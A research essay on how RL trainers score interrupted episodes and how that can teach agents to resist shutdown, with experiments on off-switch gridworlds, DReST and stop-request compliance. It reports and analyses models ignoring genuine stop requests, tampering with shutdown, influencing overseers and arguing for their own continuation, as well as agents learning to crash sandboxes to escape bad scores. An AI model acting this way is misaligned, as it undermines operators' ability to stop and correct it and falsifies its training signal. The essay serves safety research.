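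Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, had more success with penalties on specific actions. A rule engine checks each action, subtracts a penalty at the tokens of a forbidden action, and adds a credit for the corresponding correct one. The trainer normalizes these signals separately from the task reward. On Terminal-Bench, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way committed 0.66 violations (such as destructive commands) per episode, compared with 3.71 when trained on the task reward alone. It solved 9.7% of tasks, compared with 12.2% for task reward alone, a difference within the variation between runs. The penalties gave a useful gradient even when every attempt failed the task. When Li and Shi trained on a penalty alone, success fell to zero in every run because the agent could avoid all penalties by doing nothing.

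They advise penalizing only actions that a program can detect as wrong, never a lack of progress. By that rule, a trainer shouldn't penalize an agent for being interrupted, but could penalize the first command it runs after a stop request. Unlike their constraints, a stop request determines whether the agent can complete the task, so the weight on obedience would also have to make up for the lost test reward.

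## Leaving interrupted episodes out of the group

Bonuses and penalties change an interrupted episode's score but leave the episode in the group, where it affects the other episodes' advantages as well as its own. A trainer can instead leave the episode out by masking its tokens and also dropping its reward from the group's mean and standard deviation. Some systems only mask the tokens, so the episode's reward still affects the other episodes' advantages.

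### Four treatments of one group

Suppose four of eight attempts to fix a bug succeed, two fail, and an operator stops the other two. The table shows the normalized advantages for four ways of handling the stopped attempts.

| Treatment of the two interrupted attempts | Group mean | Standard deviation | Success | Failure | Interrupted | Sum over the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 0 and kept | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
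| Masked, with the 0 still in the statistics | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0 | +2 |
| Masked and removed from the statistics | 0.67 | 0.47 | +0.71 | −1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Given the mean reward of the other six | 0.67 | 0.41 | +0.82 | −1.63 | 0 | 0 |

Masking alone keeps the two interrupted attempts from being penalized, but the trainer still counts them as failures when it scores the other six. Those six succeeded 67% of the time, and the trainer compares them with a group average of 50%. Each success therefore counts for 41% more than it would if the trainer removed the zeros, and each failure counts for 29% less.

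The advantages also no longer sum to zero. If all six finished attempts open with the same command and the loss pools tokens, the command would normally get a total weight of zero because the successes and failures cancel, but here it gets +2. The update therefore makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever the finished attempts have in common, whether or not it helped.

The difference is clearest on a task that the agent has mastered. If seven attempts succeed and an operator stops the eighth, scoring the eighth 0 gives it an advantage of −2.65. Masking alone removes that penalty, but each success keeps an advantage of +0.38, with nothing to offset it. Removing the attempt from the statistics as well leaves seven equal rewards, so the group has no effect, the same result as without the shutdown.

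Filling in the mean gives the same mean-centered advantages as removal (+0.33, −0.67 and 0), but it distorts normalized advantages. The two invented rewards sit exactly at the mean, so they shrink the group's standard deviation and make every other advantage 15% larger. Yang and colleagues rejected this option for iCoder-27B for that reason. With n finished attempts out of G, the inflation is √(G/n), so the groups with the least evidence would get the largest boost. A group that lost six of its eight attempts would get advantages twice as large as it should.

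### What each treatment rewards on average

Let f be the probability that an attempt finishes without interruption, and m the success rate among attempts that finish. The recorded success rate is then P = f · m. When the trainer keeps the interrupted attempts as zeros, the expected mean-centered update is proportional to ∇P, as before.

Now suppose the trainer masks the interrupted attempts and compares the rest with a baseline b. Each finished attempt contributes its reward minus b, times its score, and the interrupted ones contribute nothing. The reward part averages to ∇P. The baseline part averages to b · ∇f, because the average score of finished attempts, counting the others as zero, is the gradient of the probability of finishing. (This is the policy gradient again, with "finished" in the role of the reward.) The expected update is therefore ∇P − b · ∇f. The baseline is P if the zeros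 stay in the statistics and m if they don't. Since ∇P = f∇m + m∇f, the three cases are

scored 0 and kept: f∇m + m∇f

masked only: f∇m + (1 − f) · m∇f

removed from both: f∇m

The ∇f term pushes the policy toward avoiding interruptions. Masking alone multiplies this term by 1 − f, the share of attempts that are interrupted, so it removes 95% of the push if operators stop 5% of attempts, but only half if they stop half. Also removing the interrupted attempts from the statistics eliminates the push, and dividing by the standard deviation doesn't bring it back on a single task. For hidden interruptions, ∇f is zero, so all three treatments have the same expected direction and differ only in size and noise.

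In the earlier crash example, careful repairs work 70% of the time and quick patches 60%, but crashes end 27% of careful repairs and 9% of quick patches. If the agent uses both equally often, the push toward careful repairs would be +0.025 without crashes. Scoring crashes as 0 changes it to −0.009, masking alone gives +0.015, and removing crashed attempts from the group gives +0.020. Removal restores the preference for careful repairs here because, within each approach, the attempts that finished are a fair sample of those that started.

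### What the training systems do

*MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest set of rules. It trains 27-billion-parameter agents on software repair, terminal work, office tasks and feature development, using groups of eight and the leave-one-out baseline. If the environment doesn't start or a service fails during the attempt, the trainer records a 0 but leaves the attempt out of both the baseline and the gradient. If fewer than two valid attempts remain, the group contributes nothing. The paper gives two reasons, which match the first two rows of the table. A service failure would otherwise count as the model's failure, and it would also raise the relative advantage of the siblings.

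They treat an attempt that runs out of time, steps or context differently, and keep it in the group. On office tasks it gets 0, because an overrun there may mean the agent repeated tool calls or produced invalid output. On other tasks the grader scores the state the agent left, and the trainer multiplies that score by 0.8. If an agent had already fixed the bug when time ran out, and the other seven attempts in its group succeeded normally, its leave-one-out advantage is therefore −0.2, instead of the −1 it would get with a score of 0.

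Exclusion also keeps crashes from distorting their task sampler, which favors tasks with a recent success rate near 25%. Their formula gives a task with eight successes in eight attempts a weight of 0.011, and one with seven in eight a weight of 0.044. If the trainer counted one crash as a failure, a mastered task would become four times as likely to be sampled again.

In iCoder-27B, Yang and colleagues retry grading when an infrastructure fault prevents a verdict, and if the retry fails too, they mark the answer −1. This marker lies outside the reward range of 0 to 1, and the trainer has to recognize it, because treating it as an ordinary reward would strongly penalize the answer. The trainer leaves marked answers out of the mean, the standard deviation and the count by which it divides the loss. In MACO-RL, Zhang and colleagues always divide by the full 256 attempts in a batch, so losing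 a tenth of them to crashes makes the update smaller, which is not necessarily true in iCoder-27B.

Pu and colleagues set aside the server's own faults before they compute the group's statistics. They point out that scoring first and masking later would leave the false failure in the mean, as in the table's second row. They also give the only indication of how much a reliable environment helps. Before they built a layer to isolate episodes and set faults aside, similar runs stalled at about 47% on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in digital applications. Comparable runs afterwards reached 73% to 74%. The old environment was also silently corrupting episodes, so they can't say how much of the gain came from removing false failures.

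Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SynPlanResearch-R1*, train agents to answer questions by searching the web, using groups of 16 attempts. About 10% to 15% of the attempts hit the token or turn limit before giving an answer. The trainer masks these attempts so that they don't destabilize the updates directly, but keeps them in the group's statistics, with a reward of −0.2, so that they still affect the comparison.

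That comparison can go wrong when no attempt succeeds. Suppose 14 attempts finish with well-formed but wrong answers, which earn 0, and two hit the limit. The mean is −0.025 and the standard deviation 0.066, so each wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.38. The trainer masks the two truncated attempts, which would have had −2.65 each, so the update only reinforces the 14 wrong answers. If the trainer had also left the truncated attempts out of the mean and standard deviation, the group would have had no effect. The reinforcement may do some good by teaching the agent to commit to an answer within the limit, but it would teach this whether or not the answer is right.

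Common libraries offer masking as a setting. Hugging Face's TRL has an option, off by default, that masks truncated answers, and NVIDIA's NeMo RL gives each sample a loss multiplier that developers can set to 0 for invalid samples. A loss mask doesn't by itself remove the attempt's reward from the group's mean, so developers who use either setting need to check how the trainer computes the advantages.

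### Who caused the fault

All of these rules depend on knowing whether the agent or the infrastructure ended the episode. Pu and colleagues rely on the server to attribute the ending, and they know of no exact way to do this when the agent runs arbitrary code inside the environment.

If the server classifies a fault the agent caused as its own, a real failure is left out of the group and the policy looks better than it is. If it classifies its own fault as the agent's, the false zero stays, and training is no worse off than under the default. Pu and colleagues call this second mistake conservative, which is fair for estimates of ability, but it penalizes good work. The penalty would be larger in their software-repair runs, where a crash or timeout that leaves no patch to review scores −0.2, below a patch that fails the tests. They did not record how many episodes they set aside, and did not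 retrain with those episodes scored as failures, so the size of either error is unknown.

Yang and colleagues use a closed list of infrastructure faults and accept reports of them only through a trusted channel, so nothing in a model's answer, such as a fake error message, can mark the episode as interrupted. These rules may not stop a model from causing a real fault, since generated code can plausibly produce a simulation timeout or a GPU failure.

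Retrying makes this more important because it removes most of the random faults. Suppose random server faults prevent 5% of verdicts, and the generated code itself breaks the grader in another 1%. After one retry, only 0.25% of answers still lack a verdict because of random faults, while the 1% fail again. The code therefore caused the failure in four fifths of the answers that the trainer then excludes. If a fault recurs for one answer while the same grader scores the other answers in its group, the answer is more likely to be the cause than the grader.

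An interrupted agent is harder to retry than a crashed grader. After a grader crashes, the generated code still exists, so the trainer can grade it again. An agent stopped halfway through a repair has to start over unless the system saved the state of its sandbox. Restarting also doesn't fix the sampling problem, because long attempts are more likely than short ones to be interrupted again.

### Selection by length

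Removing interrupted attempts trains the policy to maximize m, the success rate among attempts that finish. This is the right target only if finishing is unrelated to whether the attempt would have succeeded, and for long attempts the two are often related.

In Yang and colleagues' rollouts, the mean reward fell from about 0.27 for the shortest responses to 0.03 for medium-length ones and 0.02 for those near the cap. The longest responses never earned the full reward, and many of them repeated fragments of reasoning or code. If the trainer had excluded every response that hit the cap, it would have removed almost only failures, and the model would no longer have been penalized for rambling when it was stuck. Yang and colleagues instead limited the combined length of the prompt and response.

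Selection can also happen before training starts. Yang and colleagues' early limit on prompt length removed few training tasks but more than two thirds of the validation tasks from RealBench, a benchmark of hardware designs. The run raised no error, and its score covered only the tasks with the shortest prompts.

MACO-RL indirectly selects against slow attempts. Its agents work while the trainer updates the model, and every two or three updates the system pauses to send them the new weights and discards all unfinished attempts. If this happened once an hour and attempts started at random times, a ten-minute attempt would be lost one time in six and a forty-minute attempt two times in three. The learner accepts only complete groups, so losing one slow attempt can also keep the faster attempts in its group out of training. Fixed quotas keep the balance between task types, such as software repair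 and office work, but they don't prevent slow tasks from being underrepresented within each type.

The same system also ends the last attempt in a group at 40 minutes instead of 60 if at least 80% of the group (seven of eight attempts) has finished, except on office tasks. An attempt's time limit therefore depends on how quickly the others in its group finish. Timeouts count as budget overruns, so presumably an attempt cut off this way stays in the group and the grader scores its unfinished work.

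### A way out of a bad score

Selection by length can happen by accident, but a policy can also learn to exploit the exclusion of interrupted episodes. Suppose the agent can fix half of the bugs it is given. When it is stuck on one of the others, it either submits a bad patch, which scores 0, or runs a command that crashes the sandbox in a way that the server records as a server error.

If crashes score 0, it makes no difference whether the agent submits a bad patch or crashes the sandbox. If the trainer removes crashed attempts, the bad patch gets a negative advantage and the crash gets 0, so probability moves away from the bad patch and some of it goes to the crash. In the formula, the number of successes stays the same while f falls, and the expected update becomes −m∇f, which pushes the agent to finish less often. This push is proportional to m, the success rate among finished attempts,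 so it is strongest where the agent already does well, and it gets stronger as the agent crashes more often. An agent that crashed the sandbox every time it was stuck would have a recorded success rate of 100% but still fix only half the bugs.

A developer might notice the rise in crashes before noticing anything odd in the rewards. Yang and colleagues stop training when too many answers lack a verdict, which limits the damage from a broken grader and would also limit the rise in crashes. It is safer to exclude only interruptions that the agent can't cause. Pu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both try to do this by keeping the agent's infinite loops and overruns in the group.

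### Excluding attempts that obeyed a stop request

The four treatments also apply to stop requests. Suppose the prompt asks all eight siblings to stop, and the trainer excludes the attempts that obeyed. In the group from the table, suppose the two interrupted attempts obeyed. The other six carried on, and four of them fixed the bug.

If one logit controls the choice and the agent carries on 75% of the time, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to that logit is +0.25 for carrying on and −0.75 for obeying. When obedient attempts receive a reward of 0, the average push toward ignoring the request across the group is 0.25. Masking those attempts in the loss but keeping them in the group statistics reduces the push to 0.06, a quarter of its size. Removing them from the statistics as well reduces it to zero.

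Masking alone barely reduces the push for an agent that usually obeys. The formula keeps a share 1 − f of the push, where f is now the probability of carrying on, so an agent that ignores 1% of requests still gets 99% of it. A lone attempt that carried on and fixed the bug still gets +2.65, because the seven masked zeros remain in the group's statistics. If the trainer removes those zeros, the group has no effect unless at least two attempts ignore the request, which happens in 0.27% of groups at a rate of 1%.

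Even with interrupted episodes removed, training still affects how the agent responds to the request. In the group of eight, an attempt that ignored the request and fixed the bug gets +0.71, and one that ignored it and failed gets −1.41. These scores balance out for the decision to carry on overall, but not for the decision to carry on in particular circumstances.

Suppose the agent can tell, by the time it has to decide, whether its repair is going well. Half the time the repair is going well, and carrying on would succeed 90% of the time. Otherwise, carrying on would succeed 20% of the time. The agent carries on half the time in both situations, so the attempts in which it carries on succeed 55% of the time. Mean-centered advantages then give the following pushes toward ignoring the request.

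| Situation when the agent decides | Obedient attempts scored 0 | Obedient attempts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Repair going well | +0.113 | +0.044 |
| Repair going badly | +0.025 | −0.044 |

When interrupted episodes score zero, training pushes the agent to ignore the request in both situations. When they are left out of the group, training pushes the agent to obey if the repair is going badly, because obeying avoids a bad score, and to carry on if the repair is going well. An operator who looked only at the overall compliance rate would see no change at first, because the two effects cancel, even though the agent had stopped complying when that meant giving up a good score.

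A strong initial habit of obeying slows this down greatly. If the agent carries on only 1% of the time in both situations, nearly all groups have fewer than two attempts left after removal. The push toward ignoring the request in the good situation is then almost forty times weaker than when interrupted episodes are scored as zero, though it has the same sign.

The problem is more direct when the request reaches only one of the eight sessions, because the siblings that never saw it set the baseline. Suppose those siblings fix the bug half the time, and the request arrives when the eighth agent is nearly done and would succeed 90% of the time if it continued. With a leave-one-out baseline, carrying on then has an expected advantage of +0.4. Obeying has an advantage of −0.5 if the interrupted episode scores 0, and 0 if the trainer removes the episode from the group. Removal cuts the gap between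 carrying on and obeying from 0.9 to 0.4. The remaining gap comes from the test reward that the agent collects after ignoring the request.

### A rule for attempts that ignore the request

A trainer that excludes attempts in which the agent obeyed a request to stop therefore also needs a rule for attempts in which it disobeyed. The simplest rule excludes every attempt that received a request, whatever the agent did next. Neither obeying nor disobeying then directly affects the model, so these attempts don't teach it which to do. The rule also removes every task with a request in its prompt from training, and an agent can still avoid a likely failure by getting an operator to stop it.

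Scoring disobedient attempts 0, even when the tests pass, seems stronger, but its effect depends on which other attempts are in the group. It works in the single-session case, where the disobedient attempt gets −0.5 on average against siblings that succeed half the time, while obeying gets nothing. If all eight siblings received the request, the trainer removes the obedient ones and the rest all score 0. Because the remaining scores are identical, disobeying also gets nothing.

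To discourage disobedience in both cases, the trainer has to compare disobedient attempts with something other than each other. It could keep the obedient attempts in the group and give them a higher score, but this is in effect a bonus, so the question of its size after normalization returns. Or it could withhold the test reward and assign a fixed negative advantage, outside the group comparison, to what the agent wrote after the request. If that advantage is −1 and the agent ignores 1% of requests, the expected push toward obeying is 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099. This is slightly larger than the 0.0087 push toward disobeying that the mean-centered method produces when obedient attempts score 0. The fixed advantage also doesn't require a group with both obedient and disobedient attempts.

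The fixed penalty should cover only the tokens after the request, because the agent couldn't have known about the request earlier. The trainer has to take the request from the operator's log and the agent's reaction from the commands it ran. If a message such as "stopping as requested" were enough to exclude an attempt, an agent could write it whenever a repair was going badly. For the same reason, Yang and colleagues don't accept an answer's claim that its grader is broken. Someone also has to decide what counts as carrying on, since an agent that saves its file and closes a database connection before it stops has run two more commands and may have done exactly what the operator wanted.

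## What experiments show about interruption and trained language models

So far, only arithmetic and experiments with other kinds of reward support the claim that scoring interrupted episodes as zero can teach an agent to ignore stop requests. A direct test would train copies of one model with GRPO, score interrupted episodes differently for each copy, and then ask each copy to stop in the middle of a new task. No published study appears to have done this. The closest work is Arun-Sanjay's project plan, in *Red Button*, for an environment in which small open models would learn to accept shutdown by a monitoring agent, but the project does not aim to compare ways of scoring interruptions. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reports that language models tried to avoid shutdown less often when they pursued a modified goal, which the experiment gave them in the prompt rather than through training.

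### The off-switch as a text game

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned the gridworlds of Leike and colleagues into text. The model receives a map made of characters and chooses a direction at each step, and the prompt doesn't explain the goal. One of these gridworlds is the off-switch corridor, with its interruption cell and the button that disables it. Four models played it without any training on it. The table shows each model's average reward and average hidden score, which measures the intended behavior. The best possible result is about 40 on both.

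| Model | Collected reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −46.6 | −45.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | −33.4 | −17.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −8.9 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.6 | 41.3 |

Çağatan and Zhao read the transcripts of Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which seems to accept interruption perfectly, and found that it mistook the interruption cell for an item to collect, walked into it, and concluded that it had picked the item up. The two GPT models scored badly on both measures, which suggests that they often failed to reach the goal. These scores don't show how a model that understood the switch would behave.

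There is also no result for the off-switch task after reinforcement learning. Çağatan and Zhao trained models with GRPO, in groups of four, but on four other gridworlds, so its effect in the corridor can only be estimated. Suppose the direct route earns 41 if the agent gets through and −50 if the cell holds it, each half the time, and that pressing the button first always earns 35. If one attempt in a group of four presses the button, its normalized advantage averages +0.53, so training should teach the agent to disable the switch. In groups of two the average is zero, because dividing by the group's standard deviation preserves only which attempt did better, and each does better half the time. Without that division, the average advantage favors the button at every group size, so in this task the agent would learn to avoid interruption more slowly with the division.

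That estimate assumes the agent sometimes presses the button, which may not hold, given the results of training in gridworlds. In one gridworld, a shortcut crosses a tile where the agent loses points only when a supervisor is present. Models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters all learned the shortcut and never found the safe way around it. Since no attempt in a group took the safe route, GRPO had no safe behavior to reinforce. Neither GiGPO, which compares individual steps, nor prompts that encouraged exploration changed this. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that training widened the gap between collected reward and intended behavior, but the hidden score, which measures intended behavior, also rose. The 14-billion-parameter model started at about −63 on both measures and finished at about +40 for collected reward and +25 for the hidden score.

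The training result closest to an interruption comes from a task in which an agent has to cross an island to a goal. The agent loses a point for each step, and walking into the water ends the episode. The smaller models mistook the water for the goal, and GRPO reinforced the mistake. If three attempts wander for all 50 steps and score −50, while the fourth walks into the water after three steps and scores −3, the fourth gets an advantage of +1.73, the largest possible in a group of four. The 7-billion-parameter model had the same problem, but one of three training runs with the 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal. When every attempt fails and each step loses a point, the one that ends earliest scores best. A software agent trained with a length penalty could therefore learn to favor shutdowns on hard bugs, while the zero reward teaches it to avoid them on easy ones.

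### Rewarding indifference to episode length

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tried to train agents that don't care how long their episodes last. They used a reward called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). The agent faces the same small task 32 times, with no memory of its earlier attempts, and can collect coins and press a button that delays shutdown. Its reward for collecting a coin on attempt i is

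r = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

Here c is the value of the coin, and m is the most the agent could have collected in an episode of the length it chose. k is the number of available lengths, a is the number of earlier attempts of the same length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

The factor c/m is highest when an agent does the best it can in the time it has. A test-based reward has no such factor, so a half-finished repair gets no reward, however good the work was. The other factor lowers the reward for an episode length the more often the agent has chosen it. With λ = 0.8 and two lengths, if the agent has chosen the short one four more times than the long one, the next short episode gets 0.64 times the normal reward and the next long one gets 1.56 times. Because the agent can't remember its choices, its best policy is to choose a length at random with equal odds and then collect as much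 as possible.

For language models, Cullen and colleagues rewrote the task as a multiple-choice question and trained Llama-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, using RLOO (the leave-one-out method) with four answers per update. The 1,000 test questions used higher coin values than any in training. A model trained on the plain value of the coins delayed shutdown and took the larger coin every time. The model trained with DReST delayed shutdown on 436 questions and didn't on 564, and it always took the best coin available for the length it had chosen. In unseen gridworlds, small networks trained with DReST collected a larger share of the available coins than those trained on plain coin values (74% against 67% with PPO).

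In a further test, the model could influence the person who decides when to shut it down. In the example question, influencing the overseer raises the expected number of coins from 23.5 to 24.5, but yields fewer coins whether shutdown comes early or late. An agent that takes the odds of each length as fixed should always decline. The model trained on plain coin values chose to influence the overseer 91% of the time, and the DReST model 47%. The drop is large, but a model that had merely learned to pick between two options at random would score about the same as the DReST model. A later summary of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* on the forum LessWrong reports stronger results from a test in which models could pay to influence the time of shutdown. The mean probability of doing so fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. Random choice alone would not explain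 values that far below one half.

RLOO uses a group-relative baseline, so this experiment shows that such a baseline can preserve DReST's intended effect. Dividing by the standard deviation would preserve it less well. Suppose the trainer holds the counts fixed while it samples four answers, two of each length. If the short length has been chosen one more time than the long one, mean-centering gives the short answers an advantage of −0.11 and the long ones +0.11. If it has been chosen four more times, the advantages are −0.46 and +0.46, so the correction grows with the imbalance. Normalization makes the advantages −1 and +1 in both cases. Their direction is still right, but λ cancels out, as the coefficient did in Wang's experiments, and the policy would swing around an even split instead of settling there.

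If all four answers delay shutdown, the group is uniform and has no effect, however heavily the reward is discounted. A model that already delays shutdown every time would never learn neutrality this way, so DReST has to start while the model still makes both choices.

Nobody has tried the reward on long software tasks. For these tasks, m would be the value of the best partial repair possible in the time available. That value is hard to compute, but Cullen and colleagues say a rough approximation is enough.

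### Shutdown resistance in deployed models

In tests, some deployed models have sometimes carried on after an instruction to stop, or tampered with the mechanism that would shut them down. How often this happens varies widely with the model, the task and the wording. Training may have taught these models to put finishing the task first, or the instructions may have been unclear.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues for unclear instructions as an explanation of why models resist shutdown. He examines an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models solved mathematics problems until a message warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google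 DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also explaining how to let the shutdown happen. Thorstad adds that this was one study of one harmless task, and that most of the resistance remaining after clearer instructions came from a single model. In a small replication published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with the original prompts and in none of 100 runs with clearer ones.

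Unclear wording doesn't explain every failure to stop. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), agents built on two OpenAI models received an order to halt partway through a routine check. When the order arrived as a prompt, all 20 agents acknowledged it and finished the task anyway. Training can produce this kind of disposition. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on text that treats their continued operation as worth preserving. Some of them then argued for their own continuation in new scenarios about shutdown and replacement. But this was supervised training on written examples, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks has the same effect.

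Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful data on both explanations in *ShutdownMod*. They insert a stop request into a recording of an agent's work and let the agent check a signature that proves the request is genuine. In 63,000 tests of seven models, the agents failed to comply 0.8% of the time on software-repair tasks, 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers and 3.6% on command-line tasks. On the command-line tasks, Claude Fable 5 failed to comply 23% of the time without the signature and 0% with it, so doubt about who is asking matters a great deal. Yet in the developer sessions, 61% of the failures came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some of those agents gave unfinished work as their reason.

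### Why these tests can't identify the cause

When an agent puts unfinished work ahead of a genuine stop request, its behavior is consistent with the arithmetic in the earlier sections, but also with many other explanations. Laboratories rarely disclose how they score interrupted episodes or whether they divide by a group's standard deviation. Çağatan and Zhao note that proprietary training recipes make it impossible to isolate the effect of reward optimization on the frontier models they tested.

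Knowing how a model was trained would not be enough either. The push toward ignoring stop requests has the same sign with or without dividing by the group's standard deviation, and a value model like PPO's doesn't reverse it, so resistance in a deployed model is not evidence for one of these methods over another. A test after training also doesn't show how training changed the behavior. A model that ignores 1% of requests may have started at 0.1% or at 5%, so training may have made it worse or better. Comparing two models with different advantage formulas usually doesn't isolate the formula's effect, because their data, instructions and safety training differ too.

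### An experiment that could

To find the cause, an experimenter would have to train the same open model on the same software-repair tasks several times, changing only how the trainer handles interrupted episodes. A control arm would have no interruptions. Every other arm should use the same interruption schedule, fixed in advance at a rate of, for example, 5%, and should be run in two versions, one with hidden shutdowns and one with stop requests that the agent can see. The table gives the predictions for groups of eight episodes when the agent initially ignores 1% of stop requests.

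| Arm | Predicted push toward ignoring requests, relative to the push toward success on a task solved half the time |
|---|---|
| Zero reward, ordinary GRPO | 5.6% |
| Zero reward, mean-centered without the division | 4.0% |
| Zero reward, dynamic sampling that redraws the same prompt | 71% |
| Obedient episodes left out of both the gradient and the group's statistics | close to zero overall |
| No interruptions | none |

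Dynamic sampling that replaces a discarded prompt with a new one would be a poor choice for the third arm, because it should produce almost the same result as ordinary GRPO. If hidden shutdowns are independent of the agent's behavior, all the arms should obey stop requests equally well. If the zero-reward arm became less obedient after hidden shutdowns alone, the cause would have to be something other than the average update, such as noise or leakage between similar situations.

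Some systems have a stricter rule than the exclusion arm and apply it to the whole group. *QwenGyre* (2026), a framework for training agents on long tasks, trains on a group only after its episodes have ended with valid outcomes.

Mean-centering makes every update smaller, so learning speed is a confounder. The experimenter should tune the learning rates or compare the arms when they reach the same success rate on uninterrupted tasks. Even then, the effect of GRPO's division by the standard deviation is small at first. In the earlier model with a single logit, by the time GRPO has raised the rate of ignoring requests from 1% to 2%, the mean-centered method has raised it to about 1.6%. Reliably detecting this difference would take about 15,000 independent tests per arm. After 50% more training, the rates are 4% and 2.2%, and about 1,500 tests per arm are enough. The experiment should test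 each arm before training and at several points during it.

The held-out test would apply the method of Biyani and colleagues to recordings of tasks that the model never trained on. It gives 9,000 tests per model, but these are not independent because they come from 150 tasks and sessions. Half of the tests could state that a genuine stop request takes priority over the task. If an arm got worse only on tests without this statement, training would have changed how the model reads unclear instructions. A decline on tests with the statement would point to a stronger disposition to finish. The test also needs forged requests, because an agent that stops for anyone would otherwise look ideal. When Biyani and colleagues planted stop requests in files that the agent read, with no signature check available, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases. Their method can't detect an agent that keeps the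 operator from sending a request, so the experiment should add a test like the overseer question that Cullen and colleagues used.

Results should also be split by how close the agent is to finishing, because exclusion can change when the agent obeys without changing how often it does. Biyani and colleagues' data allow this split because they insert requests at ten random points in each recording. In their software-repair tests, the failure rate rose from 0.3% for the earliest requests to 1.2% for the latest, and agents that carried on were more likely to claim they were nearly finished when the request came late. Only a comparison with a model trained without interruptions could show whether the scoring contributed to these patterns.

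Differences between training runs matter as much as the number of tests. With one control, two versions of each of the four other arms, and five random seeds per condition, the experiment needs 45 training runs. This is feasible, since Wang's study of the prediction reward used 74.
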